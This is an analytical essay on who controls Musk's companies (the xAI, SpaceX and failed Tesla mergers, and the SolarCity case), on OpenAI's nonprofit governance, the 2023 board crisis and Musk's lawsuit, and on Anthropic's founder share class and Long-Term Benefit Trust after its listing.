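In a post on X announcing the first merger, Musk valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion after subtracting $12 billion of debt. Those figures imply that X's investors received about 29% of the combined company. Both companies were private, so neither had a stock market price to compare with his figures.

Investors in both companies had grounds to object. xAI's investors had backed an AI laboratory and now also owned part of an indebted social network, while X's investors might have thought they deserved more than 29% of the merged company. But Musk controlled both companies, and an outside investor's main options were to negotiate with him or sue. The merger also removed one conflict, because xAI no longer had to negotiate with X over the price of its data.

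The terms of the second merger are public because SpaceX later filed them with its prospectus. SpaceX's *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026) is dated 31 January and set the closing for 2 February. Each xAI share became 0.1433 SpaceX shares, or about 0.72 after SpaceX's stock split. xAI staff could instead take $75.46 in cash for each vested share. Those who took the cash missed a 28% gain by the June listing.

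SpaceX was reportedly valued at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, so xAI's shareholders received about a fifth of the combined $1.25 trillion company.

xAI had only one director, who declared the merger fair to its shareholders. SpaceX's directors approved it unanimously. The agreement's account of these approvals mentions no special committee at either company. Both boards recommended the merger to their shareholders, but Musk's control of both companies left little doubt about the result.

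SpaceX's other shareholders had the best reason to object. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) described xAI as having billions of dollars of debt and little revenue, and much of that revenue came from Musk's other businesses. If xAI was worth only $150 billion, SpaceX's existing shareholders gave up $80 billion of value. However, outside investors had agreed to buy new xAI shares six weeks earlier, which provided some independent evidence for the price.

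xAI's shareholders could object that the price was too low. The agreement provides for dissenters' rights, which usually let a shareholder refuse the exchange and ask a court to set a fair cash price. People who bought SpaceX shares in June could not challenge the ratio in a vote, since the merger was already complete. SOC Investment Group, a shareholder group, complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that the prospectus had left out the departure of xAI's co-founders after the deal, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). It sent its letter four days after the shares began trading.

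The merger also preserved Musk's voting power and later increased it. xAI's high-vote shares became ten-vote Class B shares in SpaceX, and its low-vote shares became Class A. SpaceX also took over a pay award that xAI had granted Musk in November 2025, under which he had already earned 25 million Class A shares. In March 2026 SpaceX cancelled the whole award, including those shares, and gave him 302 million restricted Class B shares instead.

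Musk can keep the new shares only if he raises SpaceX's market value to set levels and builds enormous data centres in space. The new shares already carry 3 billion votes, nearly 5% of the company's total after the listing, while the shares he gave up carried 25 million.

### What the SolarCity case adds

Tesla's purchase of SolarCity in 2016 shows how a court judges a merger when Musk has an interest in both companies. Musk was chairman of SolarCity, a solar panel installer run by two of his cousins, and he owned about 22% of each company. Tesla agreed to pay about $2.6 billion in its own shares. Some Tesla shareholders sued in Delaware, arguing that Musk had used Tesla to rescue a failing company.

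The court applied entire fairness, Delaware's strictest test, which requires both a fair process and a fair price. Musk won in 2022, as Mercer Capital's *All in the Family* (2026) recounts, and the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the decision a year later.

Vice Chancellor Joseph Slights, the trial judge, criticised the process because Tesla had not appointed a special committee and Musk had been more involved than someone with his conflict of interest should have been. But Tesla's board had hired an independent adviser and lowered its offer after the adviser found that SolarCity was short of cash. About 85% of the votes cast by shareholders without a conflict supported the purchase. Slights concluded that the price was fair and that its fairness outweighed the flaws in the process.

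Musk owned about 22% of each company (*a* and *b*), so he gained almost nothing directly if Tesla overpaid. The shareholders' better argument was that he wanted to save his family's company and his own reputation, motives the formula leaves out.

The SolarCity case suggests that a controller can successfully defend a deal made through a poor process if the price was fair. But Musk spent years defending the deal, which he might have protected more easily by using a committee at the start. By the same standard, the process behind the xAI purchase looks weak.

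Delaware's test would not automatically apply to a new merger, however, because Tesla and SpaceX are both Texas companies now. Texas law presumes that a listed company's directors acted in good faith and on an informed basis. According to SpaceX's prospectus, a shareholder must overcome that presumption and prove a breach of duty involving fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's powers. Showing only that the price was too high would probably not be enough.

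### Seven weeks of talks

In January 2026, SpaceX was considering a merger with either Tesla or xAI, according to Bloomberg's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX Said to Consider Merger With Tesla or xAI* (2026). The xAI merger closed days later. Tesla was harder to buy because Musk could not approve a deal there with his own votes.

On 20 October Musk confirmed that Tesla and SpaceX had appointed special committees to discuss a merger. He called himself "a conflicted party" and stayed out of the negotiations, according to Thesis9's *Why Did Tesla and SpaceX Call Off Their Merger?* (2026). TechSpot's *Tesla and SpaceX call off merger after failing to agree on terms* (2026) reported that the two committees had five directors between them. Robyn Denholm led Tesla's committee.

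A special committee protects other shareholders only if its members are able and willing to refuse a deal. Tesla's committee had its own advisers, but Denholm was a defendant in the lawsuits over xAI. A Delaware judge had also previously found that Tesla's directors were too close to Musk to bargain hard over his pay. SpaceX's committee was weaker because Musk can replace most of its board by written consent.

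By late November, SpaceX and Tesla were close to an all-share deal that they could agree on by the end of the year, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *SpaceX and Tesla Near a Merger* (Pritchard, 2026). CNBC reported that the negotiators were discussing a premium of 10% to 30% over Tesla's share price but could not settle on a number.

A premium paid in shares is worth less than its stated percentage, because the people who receive it also own part of the company that pays it. On 4 December SpaceX was worth $1.79 trillion and Tesla $1.62 trillion. With a 30% premium, Tesla's shareholders would have received 54% of the merged company. If the merger created no value, their stake would have been worth $1.84 trillion, a real gain of about 14%. With a 10% premium, the real gain would have been 5%. The difference to Tesla's shareholders would still have been about $142 billion,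 which is large enough to cause a serious dispute.

Tesla's share price made agreement harder. Stumpf reports in *Tesla And SpaceX Aren't Merging After All* that Jon McNeill, a former president of Tesla, said the shares had already risen about 15% and SpaceX would have had to offer another 20% to 30% on top of that. Compounded, the two increases come to 38% to 50% over the earlier price. Garrett Nelson, an analyst at CFRA Research, noted that SpaceX's shares had done worse than Tesla's during the talks, so SpaceX would have had to issue more shares.

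In filings on 7 December, both companies announced that they had failed to agree on price and other, unspecified terms (ABC News, *SpaceX, Tesla end merger talks after failing to agree on valuation*, 2026). Tesla's shares fell 10.4% that day, a loss of about $168 billion in market value, while SpaceX's fell 2.9%. Investors had evidently expected a deal to benefit Tesla's shareholders.

Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, argued that Tesla's committee could say no because Musk does not control Tesla. The outcome fits that view and is some evidence that Tesla's directors will not accept just any terms for a deal Musk wants. But neither company has disclosed who walked away. If SpaceX's committee refused to pay more, it protected Musk's finances as well as those of SpaceX's other shareholders. Raising the premium from 10% to 30% would have cost him more than $35 billion, before counting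 any gain from his Tesla pay award.

Price may not have been the only obstacle. SpaceX is a large Pentagon contractor, and Tesla has a car factory in Shanghai. Tesla's advisers had discussed spinning off, selling or closing the Chinese business before a merger, according to a Wall Street Journal report in DealStreetAsia's *Tesla weighs sale of China business*. Analysts at William Blair thought the committees had probably concluded that regulators would object.

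### The vote Tesla would have needed

Musk held 82% of the votes at SpaceX, so he could have decided any shareholder vote there. EconoTimes reported that a merger at Tesla needed at least 1.98 billion votes in favour, just over half of all shares.

If Musk has a fraction *v* of all votes and a fraction *t* of the other shares vote, the fraction of those votes he needs is

*f* > (1/2 − *v*)/(*t*(1 − *v*)).

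At a turnout of 60% this gives 63%, or 58% once the proportional votes of Musk's unearned shares are included.

Tesla could have added a second vote, limited to shareholders with no tie to Musk or SpaceX. The companies never published final terms, so it is unclear whether Tesla would have done so. Such a vote can require a majority of the unaffiliated votes cast or, more strictly, a majority of all unaffiliated shares. The table counts every voting share except Musk's as unaffiliated and excludes his unearned shares from the second vote.

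| Turnout among other shares | Support needed from those voting, with no second vote | With a second vote, majority of votes cast | With a second vote, majority of all unaffiliated shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58% | 58% | 83% |
| 70% | 51% | 51% | 71% |
| 80% | 46% | 50% | 63% |
| 90% | 41% | 50% | 56% |

The milder kind of second vote would change the result only if turnout exceeded about 72%. Above that level, Musk's shares could carry a merger that most other voters opposed if there were no second vote. When other shareholders voted on his pay award in 2025, their turnout was about 70% and their support about 71%. The same figures would have been enough to approve a merger under the milder rule, and just about enough under the stricter one.

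A second vote also might not protect people who own only Tesla. Many index funds own both companies, and a fund with the same percentage of each gains nothing from a higher price for Tesla, so it might approve a ratio that was unfair to them.

### What a merger would change

Musk told investors in October that there was "a lot of merit" in combining the companies, and listed shared work on AI software, chip design, robots and launches. Tesla sold SpaceX $626 million of batteries in the first nine months of 2026, TechSpot reported. In a merged company, the price of those batteries would no longer matter to shareholders, nor would whether Tesla or SpaceX owned an AI project or paid for Terafab. Musk would have the same stake in every part of the company, so he would have no financial reason to favour one over another.

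If SpaceX bought Tesla, conflicts with Musk's remaining private companies would continue, and Tesla's shareholders might have less protection from them. If SpaceX also kept its waiver of business opportunities, Musk might be free to take new ideas for cars and robots elsewhere.

The larger drawback would be the loss of Tesla's one vote per share. Barclays analysts estimated that Musk would own about 37% of a merged company and hold 56% of its votes (Mullick, 2026, *SpaceX-Tesla merger could provide 56% voting control for Elon Musk*). The 56% figure looks too low for a deal in which SpaceX paid with ordinary Class A shares.

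After its listing, SpaceX had about 13.1 billion shares with 64.3 billion votes, of which Musk had 53 billion. To buy Tesla at December prices without a premium, it would have issued about 11.8 billion Class A shares, with one vote each. Musk would have received about 2.1 billion of them, giving him 55.1 billion of 76.2 billion votes, or 72%. With a 30% premium, he would still have had 70% of the votes.

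Barclays' figure is close to the average of Musk's voting power at the two companies, weighted by their market values, which is about 54% at December prices. Musk would hold that share of the combined company's votes only if Tesla's shareholders received shares with about five votes each.

Tesla's shareholders other than Musk now have about 80% of its votes. After the merger, they would have owned about a third of the combined company but had only 11% of its votes. The combined company's board, unlike Tesla's, would not have been able to dismiss Musk.

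A merger would therefore have given Musk far more power over Tesla's robots than the quarter of the votes he asked for in 2024 would have. Unlike his pay award, the merger would not have required Tesla to become far more valuable first. It might have helped him earn some of the award, because only the market-value targets apply after a change of control, and a premium above about 23% would have taken Tesla past the first target.

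Tesla's shareholders could reasonably give up their votes for a good price. Only they would receive the premium, though, while the loss of a check on Musk could affect anyone who lives or works near the robots. Shareholders may not use that check for the public's benefit, but a board that can dismiss the chief executive can at least respond if his decisions become dangerous.

For now, Tesla keeps that check, and the conflicts between the companies remain. They are still building Terafab together, and Musk still has a larger stake in SpaceX than in Tesla. Both committees have disbanded, so a new attempt would have to start over. McNeill thought that could happen in about six months.

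## OpenAI and control by a nonprofit

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all of OpenAI's directors, although it owns less than a quarter of the company's shares. OpenAI started in December 2015 as just a nonprofit, so nobody owned it and its directors chose their own successors. Musk, a co-founder and the main early donor, tried in 2017 to get control of the for-profit company that the founders planned to add.

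### Musk's terms in 2017

The founders wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work better than people. By 2017 they thought the computing would cost billions of dollars, far more than a charity was likely to raise. Musk agreed that they needed a for-profit company, and he spent about six weeks negotiating its terms with Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever. OpenAI (2024) published many of their emails, which it selected to answer Musk's lawsuit, but his own testimony confirmed the main terms.

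Shivon Zilis, who carried messages between Musk and OpenAI, wrote in September 2017 that Musk seemed set on owning 50% to 60% of the company. Altman testified in 2026 that Musk had initially sought 90%, according to the German broadcaster DW. Musk also wanted to be chief executive. Brockman recalled that Musk had at first seemed open to giving Altman the job but then said people needed to know that Musk was in charge, as Dworetzky and Harris reported in *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

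Musk described his plan for the board in an email that month. The first investors, mostly Musk, would appoint four directors, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have one seat each. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or 16 people. With four seats out of 16 he would have 25% of the influence, which he called his minimum comfort level. He asked Tesla for the same percentage in 2024.

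Under Musk's plan, nobody could join or leave the board unless all but one of the existing directors agreed, which on a board of seven means six votes. Any two of Musk's four directors could therefore have blocked every new member and kept his majority. At the trial, Musk repeatedly said that his control would have faded as OpenAI gained shareholders, as his stake in Tesla had. OpenAI replied that he had never guaranteed this, according to *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* (Ortutay, 2026). The voting rule supports OpenAI on this point. New investors might well have insisted on board seats, but Musk's appointees could have refused them.

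### The co-founders' letter and the Tesla proposal

On 20 September Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman that the plan could leave Musk with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had told them he did not want that, but they doubted him because he insisted on being chief executive while saying he hated the job. Musk feared that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind could create an AI dictatorship, and they thought it was a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could do the same. Altman testified that when the co-founders asked Musk what would happen to his control if he died, Musk said it might pass to his children.

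Musk had argued that his co-founders' greatest power was their ability to leave. They replied that this would no longer be true once the company was close to AGI, because the company would then matter much more than any individual. When OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in 2023, the outcome fit Musk's view better.

The letter also criticised Altman. Brockman and Sutskever wrote that they could not understand why he wanted the chief executive's title so much, and that his reasons kept changing. They had not been able to fully trust his judgement during the talks, and they asked whether AGI was really his main motivation. But they credited him with standing up to Musk over control, an issue they had neglected because they were content with their own expected shares.

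Musk replied nine minutes later that the discussions were over and that he would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to stay. He then proposed moving OpenAI into Tesla. In February 2018 he forwarded an email that advised OpenAI to "attach to Tesla as its cash cow" and called the advice exactly right, according to an earlier OpenAI post (2024). Brockman and Sutskever had already objected to using Tesla for a possible chip purchase because Tesla's duty to maximise shareholders' returns did not fit OpenAI's mission.

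Musk left OpenAI's board that month and said he would pursue AGI at Tesla. His statement is useful evidence for the Tesla shareholders who later sued him over xAI.

### What each side says about the break

Musk says he gave about $38 million to a charity whose leaders then turned it into a business for their own benefit. He testified that he knew about the early for-profit talks but that Altman assured him OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, according to Reuters' *Musk testifies he did not read 'fine print'* (2026). He said he objected only to converting a charity into a for-profit company, not to for-profit AI companies in general. He also came to believe that his co-founders wanted a company in which they would own as much as possible, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026).

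OpenAI says Musk also wanted a for-profit company and left because the others would not let him control it. In his lawsuit, Musk quoted notes of a September 2017 call in which he said OpenAI should remain "essentially" philanthropic. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) includes more of the notes, in which Musk discussed how to move from a nonprofit to some kind of corporation and said the nonprofit should continue "in some form".

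Brockman's private notes from November 2017 are more awkward for OpenAI. He wrote that it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting it without him. OpenAI says that Musk was then asking Brockman and Sutskever to commit to the nonprofit, and that they refused because they might not keep that promise. The notes support this, but Brockman also wrote that Musk could correctly say they had not been honest about still wanting a for-profit company without him.

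The documents show that all four men were willing to add a for-profit company and disagreed mainly about who would control it. That makes it hard to see the dispute as one between a defender of charity and people who wanted profit. Musk also had a conflict of interest. While he was on OpenAI's board, he asked its researchers to help with Tesla's driver-assistance software and then recruited one of them, Andrej Karpathy. Tesla's shareholders later accused him of moving staff from Tesla to xAI.

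### How the nonprofit governed the company

In 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could take investors' money, and the nonprofit's board controlled it. Investors got a claim on profits but no vote for directors. OpenAI capped their returns, at 100 times the investment for the first round, and anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. In its terms, the company warned investors that the mission came before profit and advised them to think of an investment as like a donation.

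Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and had committed about $13 billion by 2023. It supplied OpenAI's computing and had a licence to use OpenAI's models, but it had no vote on the board. The licence did not cover AGI, and the directors could decide when OpenAI had achieved it.

Six directors therefore had nearly complete legal control of a company funded by others. They could dismiss the chief executive without consulting investors, who had no power to replace the directors.

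### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 four of the six directors (Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo) removed Altman as chief executive and took him and Brockman off the board. In public they said only that Altman had not been consistently candid with them. In testimony for the 2026 trial, Toner said the directors had acted on a pattern of behaviour, including Altman's resistance to their oversight, rather than a single event (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026). Sutskever confirmed that he had written the board a memo accusing Altman of lying repeatedly and setting executives against each other. Altman told the jury he was honest and trustworthy.

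Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Sutskever signed too, and testified that he had changed sides to try to keep the company from being destroyed. Altman returned on 22 November, and of the four directors who had removed him, only D'Angelo kept a seat.

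The directors clearly had the legal power to act, but they could not keep the company running without its staff. Microsoft already had the computers that OpenAI's models ran on and a licence to the models, so it could have continued much of the work if the staff had moved there. The employees were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and a long fight could have ended the sale.

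The directors weakened their position by explaining so little. Employees had to choose between a chief executive they knew and a brief statement from a board that most of them did not know. Some might have hesitated if they had read Sutskever's memo, though many would probably have backed Altman anyway. The board also went through two interim chief executives in three days, which suggests it had not found a successor the staff would accept before it removed Altman.

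If OpenAI's board fired its chief executive again, as it did in 2023, the outcome might be different. The company had about 4,500 employees in 2026, too many for a rival to hire in a weekend, and it now buys computing from several suppliers. But its employees' shares are also worth far more, which gives them a stronger reason to resist anything that might lower the price.

### Musk's bid and the 2025 restructuring

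In February 2025 Musk and a group of investors, including his AI company xAI, a rival of OpenAI, offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. OpenAI was then planning to make its for-profit company independent of the nonprofit, which would receive shares in return. The bid complicated that plan because a charity must get fair value for what it gives up, and the value of those shares could now be compared with Musk's offer.

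OpenAI's board rejected the offer unanimously. When a listed company's board rejects a bid, the buyer can appeal directly to the shareholders. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so Musk could not do this. He told Tesla's shareholders that he needed a quarter of the votes partly to guard against a takeover, but OpenAI's nonprofit had stronger protection without giving anyone a large stake. Musk's lawyers said he would withdraw the bid if OpenAI remained a charity, so he may have intended it mainly to obstruct the conversion.

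In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI said the nonprofit would keep control. In a revised restructuring completed that October, the company became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no cap on profits. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint and replace all the company's directors.

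| Holder | Stake in October 2025 | Stake in 2026 | Value at $852 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | About 26% | 22.5% | $192 billion |
| Microsoft | About 27% | 23.3% | $199 billion |
| Employees and other investors | About 47% | 54.2% | $462 billion |

The foundation's and Microsoft's percentage stakes in OpenAI fell by almost the same proportion, as they would if OpenAI issued new shares and neither sold any. The foundation can still appoint the whole board because that right does not depend on the size of its stake.

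Removing the profit caps changed what the nonprofit could gain from OpenAI's success. Suppose the company eventually produces a total value *V* for its owners, and the old caps would have limited investors to *C*. Under the old rules the nonprofit would have received whatever was left, *V* − *C*. With its 2026 stake it gets 0.225*V*, so the old rules would have been better for it if

*V* − *C* > 0.225*V*, which is the same as *V* > 1.29*C*.

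In a hypothetical case where the caps total $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the old rules if the company were worth $1 trillion, and would now get $225 billion. If the company were worth $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $4 trillion under the old rules and would now get $1.1 trillion. It also has a warrant for additional shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, which would recover some of the difference. The nonprofit is therefore richer under the new rules if OpenAI is merely very successful, but it gave up much of its claim on the extraordinary profits that the caps were meant to capture for the public.

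### The conditions on safety

The two attorneys general could have gone to court to stop the restructuring, because their offices supervise charities. OpenAI accepted several conditions to avoid this:

- When the company's directors decide questions of safety and security, they may consider only the mission and not shareholders' returns.
- A Safety and Security Committee of the foundation's board can require the company to reduce a model's risks or halt its release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds.
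- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but may not be one of its directors.
- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including Kolter, had to be people who did not also sit on the company's board.
- OpenAI must tell Delaware's attorney general in advance about significant changes to its governance. It also promised California that it would stay in the state.

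The first condition is much stricter than the usual rule for a public benefit corporation, whose directors balance profit with the public purpose. If a delay for safety testing costs OpenAI's investors $10 billion, the directors are not supposed to consider that loss. The second condition gives people outside the company's management a power over releases that shareholders of an ordinary company never get. Altman suggested something similar in November 2015, when he told Musk that OpenAI's bylaws would require the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity.

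### Microsoft's position

Microsoft owns slightly more of OpenAI than the foundation does but appoints no directors. Its influence comes mainly from contracts. Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft could use OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any developed after OpenAI reached AGI. OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

Before the same agreement, OpenAI's directors could limit what Microsoft received by declaring that OpenAI had achieved AGI. The agreement took away their power to do this alone by requiring a panel of independent experts to verify such a claim. This protected Microsoft from a declaration made for commercial reasons, but it left the nonprofit with less leverage over OpenAI's largest investor.

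OpenAI gained some freedom in return, because Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply new computing. Musk asked at the trial whether people wanted Microsoft to control AGI, according to Michigan Public (2026). Microsoft cannot choose OpenAI's board or order the company to release a model, but it can make some decisions expensive, as any large supplier could.

### The verdict in Musk's lawsuit

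Musk sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI in federal court in August 2024, after withdrawing an earlier case in a California state court. He alleged that they had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped with the breach. He wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and unwind the restructuring. He also sought as much as $134 billion for OpenAI's charitable arm, about 3,500 times what he had given. His damages expert traced that much of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations, according to Schrager, who covered the trial for the Daily Journal.

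On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Elon Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. The jurors did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* adds that they also did not decide the claim against Microsoft, or OpenAI's defence that Musk had himself acted improperly by trying to hire its staff for a rival business.

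The result depended on when Musk knew enough to sue. Fortune (2026) reported a time limit of three years, so his suit would be too late if he knew enough before August 2021. Musk testified that he concluded only in late 2022 that Altman was trying to "steal the charity", which would mean he sued in time. He objected that year to OpenAI's $20 billion valuation and to Microsoft's investment, and he said the nonprofit had become secondary to the business.

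OpenAI pointed to two earlier events, the end of Musk's direct donations in 2017 and the creation of its for-profit arm in 2019. The emails contain strong evidence that Musk knew about the for-profit arm at the time. OpenAI sent him a draft of the 2019 announcement, and he asked only for a clear statement that he had no financial interest in the new company. He could still argue that a small for-profit arm was acceptable and that the harm came later, when it outgrew the charity. The jurors evidently thought he should have acted sooner.

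Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" in a post quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* (2026). He said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to The Decoder (2026). The judge suggested that he would struggle there because the timing was a question of fact and the jury had substantial evidence for its finding, Fortune reported. No appeals court had changed the result by early December 2026.

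Musk is right that the court never decided the central accusation. For now, the main legal restraint on OpenAI's use of charitable assets is supervision by the two attorneys general, who do not need to have been donors to act.

### The planned share offering

The verdict removed one obstacle to listing OpenAI's shares. When the company announced its confidential filing in June 2026, it said it had not decided when to list (Wehner, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, 2026). In September Altman ruled out a listing that year. He said OpenAI had a lot to do on safety, on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), and on cooperation between the industry and governments (Ma, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, 2026).

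Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, reported that market conditions were not the reason for the delay. Altman's safety explanation may be sincere, but weak demand in OpenAI's private fundraising that autumn would also have given the company a reason to put off a listing until the first half of 2027.

A public listing would reduce the foundation's economic stake, but the foundation would keep control as long as the charter still gave it the right to appoint directors. If OpenAI sold $80 billion of new shares at its $852 billion valuation, the foundation's stake would fall from 22.5% to about 20.6%. New shareholders could sue or sell their shares, but they could not elect a different board.

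### How much the foundation can restrain the company

Critics of the restructuring, including the consumer group Public Citizen, argue that the foundation controls the company mostly on paper. When the new structure took effect, all of the foundation's directors except Kolter also sat on the company's board, including Altman and the other three members of the safety committee. A person who approves a risky release as a company director may be reluctant to stop it later as a foundation director.

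The condition that two directors serve only the foundation does little to fix this. A majority on a nine-member foundation board is five votes, so to act against the company's board, those two would need the votes of three directors who also sit on it. If most of the foundation's directors were separate, they could replace the company's directors without their votes.

OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy told the jury in May 2026 that the foundation was probably the best-resourced nonprofit in the world, with about $200 billion in assets, and that two attorneys general oversaw it, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. OpenAI also emphasises that the foundation can replace the company's directors at any time. These claims are true, but the foundation's wealth is a poor measure of its independence because nearly all of it is OpenAI stock. If halting a model reduced the company's value by $10 billion, the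 foundation would lose about $2.25 billion for its charitable work. Its directors could reasonably disagree about whether halting the model or preserving that money would do more good.

One advantage of overlapping boards is that people who sit on both see the company's plans early and can object before it has spent money on a release. Toner has said that OpenAI's board learned of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 from Twitter, and directors who know so little about a company cannot supervise it well. Kolter's right to attend the company's meetings gives him much of the information that a member of both boards would have, without making him responsible for the company's commercial results. OpenAI could give more of the foundation's directors the same right.

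The attorneys general are more independent, since OpenAI does not appoint them. They are useful against a charter change or a sale of charitable assets, which OpenAI must usually plan months ahead. They are less likely to know that a particular model needs another month of testing. Whether to delay a model for more testing still depends on the safety committee, and on whether its members will overrule a company that most of them also help to run.

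## Anthropic and control split between founders and a trust

The foundation that appoints OpenAI's directors would lose money if the directors held back a profitable model, because almost all the foundation's wealth is OpenAI stock. Anthropic tried to avoid this problem by having most of its directors elected by its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no claim on the company's profits. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, it also gave seven of its co-founders a special share with just over half of the votes on most other matters.

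### The trust as designed in 2023

Anthropic described the trust in 2023 as an independent body of five trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The company created a special class of stock, Class T, that lets the trust elect directors. Anthropic designed the trust so that trustees would have no financial interest in the company. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, so shareholders cannot vote them out.

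The trust's power was to grow in stages until it could elect a majority of the board, by 2027 at the latest. As an emergency override, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. Without this override, the trustees, who have no stake in the company and pick their own successors, might make a serious mistake that nobody could correct. But shareholders could also use it to remove a trust that was doing its job, so the size of the required majority matters a great deal.

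### The five classes of shares

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, set out the structure that took effect with the listing. *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed the day before the company priced its shares, contained essentially the same terms.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
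| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes most directors | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

General votes cover matters put to shareholders as a whole, including the election of the directors the trust does not choose. Class F and Class T have one share each.

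Anthropic priced the offering at $83 a share on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026). It covered 980 million Class A shares, of which existing shareholders sold about 24 million. Two days later, Anthropic announced that the banks had used their option to buy more, which brought the total to 1,127 million shares, worth $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). The company sold more stock privately at the same time as the offering. It expected to keep about $117 billion from the two sales after fees, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

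Lichtenberg reported that the company's own Public Benefit Fund received another 846.8 million Class N shares, roughly a twentieth of Anthropic. They were worth $70 billion at the offering price. The OpenAI Foundation holds both its charitable wealth and the right to appoint the board, whereas Anthropic's fund holds the wealth but has no votes, which belong to a separate trust. If halting a model cut Anthropic's value by $10 billion, the fund would lose roughly $500 million, but the trustees would not be responsible for the fund's money.

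### Who wins an ordinary vote

Any four of the seven founders can decide an ordinary resolution. The founders direct the Class F share by majority vote, and it carries 50.1% of the vote, which is enough even if every Class A share is voted the other way. Three founders who disagree cannot split the Class F vote, but they can vote their own Class A shares against the proposal.

The seven include Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, who is the president and chairs the board. The other five are Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown. The Amodeis would need two of those five to vote with them to win. Ben Mann has no part in Class F, but Anthropic said it was still fair to call him a co-founder, according to *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026).

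New stock does not dilute Class F because its votes are a fixed percentage of the total, unlike those of a ten-vote share. If the Class A shares have *a* votes, the Class F share has

(0.501/0.499)*a*, or about 1.004*a*.

If Class A has 10 billion votes, Class F has about 10.04 billion. If Anthropic issues another billion Class A shares, Class F automatically gains about a billion votes and keeps its 50.1%, even though the founders' economic stake shrinks.

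Each of the seven founders also owns about 240 million Class A shares. Together, these make up roughly 9% of the company's shares and a larger percentage of its Class A shares, so the founders control at least 54% of general votes if they vote together.

### Who elects the directors

The trust elects four of the seven directors, and the founders' votes decide the other three. Before the listing, investors with preferred shares chose one of those three. Under the new structure, Class A and Class F shareholders vote together on all three, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a reprinted Reuters report. The founders cannot weaken the trust by adding seats to the board, because the trust's directors must be a majority of the authorised number of directors.

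Neither the trust nor the founders can remove the other's directors by an ordinary vote. The trust therefore cannot take Dario Amodei off the board. But a board majority can normally dismiss a chief executive, so four directors elected by the trust could remove him from that job, a power SpaceX's directors do not have over Musk.

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), citing the prospectus, notes that the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. They cannot order Anthropic to withhold a model or change what it refuses to do, but they can advise the company or choose directors who would make those decisions. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions, which is true only indirectly.

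The trust can at least learn of some plans in time to act. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by loops (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the charter in force before the listing required Anthropic to warn the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

### When the founders cannot agree

If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the Class F shares, the Class F votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the holders of Class A shares decide the result. For example, if 55% of Class A votes support a proposal, 55% of Class F votes support it too, and it passes.

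Seven founders who all vote yes or no cannot tie, but they can deadlock if one abstains or leaves and the other six split evenly. Three of the six could then refuse to compromise because they expect outside shareholders to take their side.

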